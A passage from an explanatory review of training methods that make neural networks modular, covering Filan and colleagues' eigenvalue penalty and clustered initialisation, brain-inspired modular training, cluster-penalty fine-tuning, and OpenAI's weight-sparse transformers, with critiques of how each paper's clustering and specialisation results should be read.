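| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

In the pruned networks, the penalty reduced the share of weight leaving the average cluster from 59% to 46%. But the n-cut of the shuffled copies also fell, by 70% as much, so most of the improvement comes from a change in the sizes of the weights, and the rest from their arrangement.

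Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut of the shuffles by more than that of the networks themselves, and the penalised networks ended up harder to divide than random arrangements of their own weights. The paper's summary that the penalised networks are more clusterable "both in absolute and relative terms" is therefore true only of the pruned ones.

The summary also describes the loss of accuracy as small. Accuracy did not fall without pruning, but with pruning the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%. These networks have only about 12,000 weights before pruning, so a larger network might lose less accuracy.

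The choice of eigenvalues may have limited the effect, since the second to fourth eigenvalues concern divisions into up to four groups, while the n-cuts in the table are for 12 groups. Training can also lower the penalty without dividing the network into sizable modules, because a few nearly disconnected neurons are enough to bring an eigenvalue close to zero.

### Starting from clustered weights

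The other method that Filan and colleagues tried changes only the starting weights, so it adds almost no computation. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random. They multiplied every weight between neurons with different tags by 0.6, and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. One pair in ten shares a tag, so the average size of the weights stays the same (0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1), but about 46% of the weight between hidden layers now joins neurons with the same tag, instead of 10%.

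In perceptrons, this worked much better than the eigenvalue penalty. Pruned MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 5.750, against 9.200 for shuffled versions of the same networks. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 6.265 and 9.065. Each of the 20 networks, pruned or unpruned, had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions, and test accuracy did not fall. The shuffled versions had almost the same n-cut as those of ordinary pruned perceptrons (9.183 on MNIST), so the gain here comes from the placement of the weights, not their sizes.

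Passing the shuffle test means less here than it does for an ordinary network, because the researchers planted the groups. Pruning may also have protected the groups, because weights between tags start at about an eighth the size of the others. The result shows that a network can learn to read digits without destroying its planted groups, but it doesn't show that the groups are useful.

The method largely failed in convolutional networks. The small ones trained on MNIST had an n-cut of 10.528 before pruning, barely below the 10.658 of their shuffles, and after pruning they were harder to divide than their shuffles. No VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 was easier to divide than all of its shuffles. But Filan and colleagues used milder factors for convolutional networks than for perceptrons, 0.8 and 2.8, which put only 28% of the weight within tags. The difference in results could therefore come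 from the architecture, the factors, or both.

### Separate wiring and shared tasks

A network can have well-separated clusters that all do the same task. Suppose a digit classifier has four clusters with no weights between them. Each receives the whole image, learns to recognise all ten digits, and adds its scores to the output. A penalty on weights between clusters would be zero, even though the clusters do not divide the task.

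Clusters that don't specialise may be copies, each good enough alone, or they may each be unreliable alone and accurate only when their votes are combined. Researchers can distinguish both cases from real specialisation by running one cluster with the others switched off, then the others with that cluster switched off, and measuring performance on each task separately.

| What the clusters do | One cluster alone | All clusters except that one |
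|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | Good at its own task, poor at the others | Poor at its own task, good at the others |
| Copies | Good at every task | Good at every task |
| Voting | Poor at every task | Poor at every task |

Real networks will fall between these rows, so the results also need a baseline, such as random groups of the same size or a network trained without the penalty. The training data must also contain more than one task, or the network has nothing to divide among modules. Filan and colleagues report n-cuts and accuracy for their two methods but no tests of this kind, so their results concern only the wiring.

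### Placing neurons in space

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, took their method from brains, where a long connection costs energy and space. In brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), every neuron gets a position, and each connection costs its length times its absolute weight:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum d\,|w|, \qquad d = A\,|x - x'| + y$$

*x* and *x′* are the positions of the two neurons along their layers, from 0 to 1, and *y* is the distance between layers. Biases also have a small penalty. With *A* = 0, every connection is equally long and the penalty is ordinary L1 regularisation. For one set of tasks, Liu and colleagues used *A* = 2 and *y* = 0.1. The penalty per unit of weight is then 0.1 for a connection to the neuron directly opposite and 2.1 for a connection from one end of a layer to the far end of the next.

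Training can get stuck with useful connections that are too long. Liu and colleagues therefore pause training every 200 steps and swap pairs of neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights, if this shortens the connections. A swap doesn't change what the network computes. The procedure resembles Kernighan–Lin, except that it moves neurons around a layout instead of between two groups.

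One test used four inputs and two outputs, where the first output depends only on *x*₂ and *x*₄ and the second only on *x*₁ and *x*₃. The trained network split into two parallel parts, one for each output. In another test, the outputs were *x*₁², *x*₁² + *x*₂² and *x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃². One layer of the trained network had only three active neurons, one for each square, and the outputs shared them.

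Liu and colleagues say that performance fell modestly or not at all. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. On two of the three formula tasks, the error grew by factors of about 8 and 11 but remained small.

Short connections don't guarantee modules. If every neuron connects only to the few neurons nearest to it in the next layer, the network is one continuous band. It has a low n-cut, because any cut across the band severs few connections, but no cut is more natural than another.

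Modules that look separate can also share a task. Liu and colleagues trained a perceptron to add two numbers modulo 59, and its connections formed three separate trees. Removing one tree reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the tree. They conclude that the three modules jointly produce each answer, much like a majority vote that corrects errors. This is the voting case, and it is unsurprising because the network had only one operation to learn.

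The trees also varied between runs. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 to the starting weights noticeably changed the later layers. The networks usually ended up with an odd number of trees, which fits the idea of voting, but the exact boundaries depend partly on the random starting weights.

Tasks with several parts are a better test. *Growing Brains* (2023) trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks with the same kind of penalty, and modules in the layout emerged together with functional modules. Soligo and colleagues also built on BIMT to train their grid-world agents.

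### Penalising weights between preset clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, choose the clusters before training starts. They cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, usually four, and match each block with one in the next layer. The choice of blocks is arbitrary, because neurons in a new network are interchangeable. Starting from spectral clusters gave a small advantage that disappeared during training. The training then rewards a high value of

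$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{same cluster}} w^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} w^2}$$

A random division into *k* clusters has a *C* of about 1/*k*. With four clusters, the matrices of Pythia-70m, a small language model, initially had a *C* of 0.24, no better than chance. After two rounds of fine-tuning with the reward, *C* was 0.97.

Squaring the weights in *C* makes clusters look more separate than an n-cut would. Suppose a cluster has one internal weight of 10 and 100 outgoing weights of 0.1. Half of its total absolute weight is on outgoing connections, but *C* is 0.99. Many small connections could therefore carry a lot of information between clusters that look almost separate.

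Golechha and colleagues ran both tests from the table above on networks trained on CIFAR-10, keeping only one cluster on and switching one cluster off. One cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. A third could recognise ships on its own and also helped with airplanes and birds. The clusters therefore specialised, at least for some classes. Accuracy was above 95% for every class, far higher than a network this small should reach on new images, so the tests probably used training images.

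They also pruned the networks to find the smallest circuit for each class. The circuits of ordinary networks had 61% more parameters on average than those of the clustered networks, ranging from 33% to 90% more depending on the class. On MNIST, the range was 8% to 68%. Training had already pushed the weights between clusters towards zero, which left less to prune and explains part of the difference, so the smaller circuits are not evidence of specialisation.

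Results from GPT-2 small suggest that the clusters hold copies of the same computation. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text while dividing its neurons' input and output weights into four clusters. They then tested whether each cluster could still predict samples that the full model had predicted correctly when the other three were switched off. In an ordinary fine-tuned model, about 30% of the samples needed more than one cluster, compared with about 1% in the clustered model.

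They interpret this as specialisation, since most samples seem to need only one or two clusters. But according to an appendix, they counted the clusters that could not make the prediction alone. A count of one therefore means that each of the other three clusters could make the prediction alone, so the clusters aren't dividing the work between them. This count was more common in the clustered model.

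The prediction might also survive because it hardly depends on the clusters, since the attention heads and the residual stream stay on during these tests. Switching off all four clusters at once would show whether this is the case. Shilov and colleagues included this kind of control in their tests of neuron communities.

Accounts of the project differ on whether clustered models specialise more. Golechha (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, called the penalty an "enmeshment loss" and reported different, disjoint and smaller circuits for the CIFAR-10 classes. The February 2025 version also reported clusters that specialise. In another version of the abstract, Golechha and colleagues add an experiment with Google's Gemma model on chemistry data and report that clustered models do not specialise more. That version is probably the later one, and it fits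 the GPT-2 results better.

Training a network this way also reduces what it can represent. The number of nearly perpendicular directions available for superposition grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Golechha and colleagues point out that four separate spaces of 16 dimensions hold far fewer such directions than one space of 64. This should make the features in each cluster easier to list, but a model that needs all of its capacity would perform worse.

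A small transformer trained on modular addition with the penalty solved the task with no loss of performance, even though every component was completely divided. Its embeddings resembled those of ordinary networks trained on the same task, so the penalty apparently changed only the network's layout and not the algorithm it learned.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers to have very few connections, without explicitly encouraging clusters. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training progressed, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models, compared with one in ten in the perceptrons that Filan and colleagues pruned.

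The researchers trained these sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other node frozen at its average value. A node is a small unit, such as a single neuron, an attention channel, or a read from or write to one coordinate of the residual stream. At the same level of performance, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models.

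The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy the mark's type to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues also tested their understanding of a circuit by predicting its mistakes. The circuit for nested lists detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence about function than a lesion, because the researchers hadn't used these inputs to find the circuit.

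These circuits pass two of the tests for a module. Each circuit is enough for its task, and removing it severely damages performance on that task. The results don't show how removing it affects the other 19 tasks. If it damages them as well, they share nodes with the circuit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that in the more complex circuits, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also do other work, though much less than in dense models.

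The circuits also lack the narrow interfaces that partitioning is meant to find. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 edges in total, but the circuit uses only 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, while a simplified drawing of the circuit needs only 4. If all edges had the same weight, a partitioning algorithm would be unlikely to keep these nodes together. Some of the extra edges may be unimportant, partly because the training program is designed to leave every neuron with at least four non-zero weights.

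An algorithm that partitions the weights has no list of tasks to start from. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace the string circuit without task data, but think this would probably be difficult for the bracket circuit. Sparse training lets researchers find small circuits for behaviours they already know they want to explain, but it doesn't yet give them a list of the network's parts.

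This method also takes much more computation than the others. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. Making a model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves its performance and makes its circuits smaller, but they have not scaled past tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. In preliminary experiments, they also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned bridges that translate between the two. Changing a quote-type signal in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to output the other kind of quotation mark.

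Later work examines even smaller pieces, down to individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) presents evidence that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. A weight with a clear meaning helps a reverse engineer as a labelled gate does, but the engineer still has to work out which weights belong together.

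Gao and colleagues have published their models' weights and the circuits for their tasks. Other researchers could partition these sparse weight graphs, compare the clusters with the circuits, and repeat the comparison on shuffled copies of the graphs. The circuits cover only 20 simple behaviours and may overlap, but they would provide a partial answer to check the clusters against, which trained networks usually lack.
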